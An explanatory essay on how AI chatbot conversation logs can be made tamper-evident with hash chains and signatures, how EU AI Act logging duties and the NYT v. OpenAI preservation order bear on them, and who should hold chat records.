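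A log doesn't help if the operator can secretly rewrite it after a complaint. To prevent that, programmers use a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one, so the entries form a chain.

A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Each letter has a value, from A = 1 to Z = 26, and the fingerprint is the sum of those values plus three times the previous fingerprint. For example, Anna, who takes warfarin, might ask whether she can take both painkillers, and the assistant might wrongly answer "yes".

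| Entry | Text | Letter total | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOTH OK | 71 | 71 + 3 × 0 | 71 |
| 2 | YES | 49 | 49 + 3 × 71 | 262 |
| 3 | THANKS | 73 | 73 + 3 × 262 | 859 |

After Anna falls ill, a dishonest employee changes entry 2 to "NO". Its letter total is now 29, so its fingerprint should be 29 + 213 = 242, but the log still has 262. If the employee replaces 262 with 242, entry 3's fingerprint should be 73 + 3 × 242 = 799, but the log still has 859. Changing one entry breaks the chain from that point on.

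The employee could also recalculate every fingerprint from the change onward, which takes a computer little time even for a long log. The new chain would be consistent, and only someone with an outside copy of the old final fingerprint, 859, could tell that it was false. The operator should therefore send fingerprints regularly to an independent timestamping service, for example, or to each user with the reply.

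A *digital signature* adds proof of who issued the fingerprint. The operator creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If Anna has a signed copy of 859, the company can't plausibly claim she made it up. A signature wouldn't stop the company from altering the log and signing it again, but two conflicting signed versions would be strong evidence of tampering.

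The toy fingerprint is easy to fool, because any text whose letters add up to 49 could replace "YES". Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two different texts with the same fingerprint. But even a perfect chain protects only the records added to it, and can't show that the operator logged every conversation.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as *high-risk*. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they worked (European Commission). Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection rules, provide otherwise (activeMind.legal). Article 26 puts a similar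 duty on deployers, the organizations that use the systems, also with a six-month minimum, according to the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, delayed them. According to the law firm Cooley, it came into force on 27 July.

| High-risk systems | New start date |
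|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives these dates and also mentions a grace period for some older systems. A program that screens job applicants would fall into the first group. A general assistant that tells Anna about painkillers normally falls into neither group, and most airline chatbots wouldn't either. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 is about tracing how a system functioned and doesn't give users a right to a copy of what they read.

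Six months may also be too short. Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot less than three months after the chat, but the tribunal decided the case a year after that. A six-month minimum works only if the operator preserves the relevant log as soon as somebody complains.

### The order to keep deleted chats

Users, however, have good reasons to want fewer records. The clearest example comes from The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The newspaper alleges that ChatGPT can reproduce its articles, and users' chats might show how often it does. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to stop deleting potentially relevant replies. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that this included temporary chats and replies to developers' paying customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

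The court reasoned that even short-lived data can be critical evidence once a lawsuit has begun, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. The judge turned down OpenAI's request to reconsider, saying it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. This makes sense for litigants, since nobody can restore a deleted chat. But the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep had done nothing wrong and weren't part of the lawsuit. Some had chosen temporary chats because the company promised to delete them.

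The two sides agreed to end the order, effective 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving replies from accounts that both sides had agreed on. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) confirms that the newspaper still wanted data from April to September 2025. A user outside the exempt regions who deleted a chat in June might therefore have wrongly assumed that it was gone.

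The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names and addresses helps protect users' privacy, but someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce may still be recognizable.

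### What people lose when operators keep everything

People may ask less if they expect strangers to read their questions. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much the US government was monitoring the internet. Confiding in a chatbot differs from reading an article, but it usually reveals more. A parent worried about an accidental overdose, or a teenager with a question about sex, could be worse off for not asking.

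Stored chats can also leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. Better security would have prevented that, but deleting chats removes the risk of a later leak even if security fails.

Logs also make it easier to watch people. NARA gives the example of an agency that records everything its employees do on its AI platform and then uses the log to investigate one of them. That may be justified when the suspicion is serious, as in Bellingham. But the Washington cities' records also included requests for advice about an employee with ADHD and for help declining a birthday invitation. Those chats were of little use for holding the government to account, and some were about people who had never used the chatbot.

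### Who should hold the record

One remedy is to give the record to the user and let the operator delete its own copy. The user would receive the reply with a signed fingerprint, so that either side could later prove what the assistant wrote. In the toy log, the operator could erase "YES" without breaking the chain, because it would keep the letter total of 49 and the fingerprint would still come to 49 + 213 = 262. A real system would add random characters to each text before calculating its fingerprint and give those characters to the user, so that nobody else could work out the answer by trying "yes" and "no".

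That would have suited Moffatt, who had a reason to save and share the chat. It wouldn't have helped Origin SmartCity, because the employee who wrote the prompts had no reason to volunteer them. It could also fail after a death, when the family may be unable to unlock the user's phone. Users could reduce that risk by naming someone to receive their chats, but few would think of it before a crisis.

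Short retention protects the most people for the least effort, since very few chats become evidence. But some harm comes to light slowly. With 30-day deletion, Air Canada would have deleted its copy of the chat before Moffatt emailed the screenshot. The operator would also be unable to trace and warn people who had received a faulty answer more than a month earlier.

*Sealed logs* are a compromise. The operator encrypts old chats and gives part of the key to an independent body, so neither can read them alone. This would stop a curious employee and most hackers. A rule that only a court could order the log opened would also block employers and casual government requests. But the New York Times case shows the risk of relying on courts alone. One order covered the chats of people all over the world, and the judge could have ordered sealed logs preserved just as easily. The later arrangement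 for agreed accounts was much better targeted. Courts could start with that kind of arrangement and require a specific reason before extending an order to anyone else's chats.

The right choice depends mostly on whose conversation it is. When officials use AI to award contracts or make decisions, the public has a claim to the record, and the officials shouldn't be the only ones who hold it. Separate work accounts would protect officials' private chats and avoid the need to sort them out later. For ordinary users, a better default seems to be deletion after about a month, with a signed copy for anyone who wants one. If a user or a bereaved family reports serious harm within that month, the operator could freeze that account's log until a court decides who may read it.
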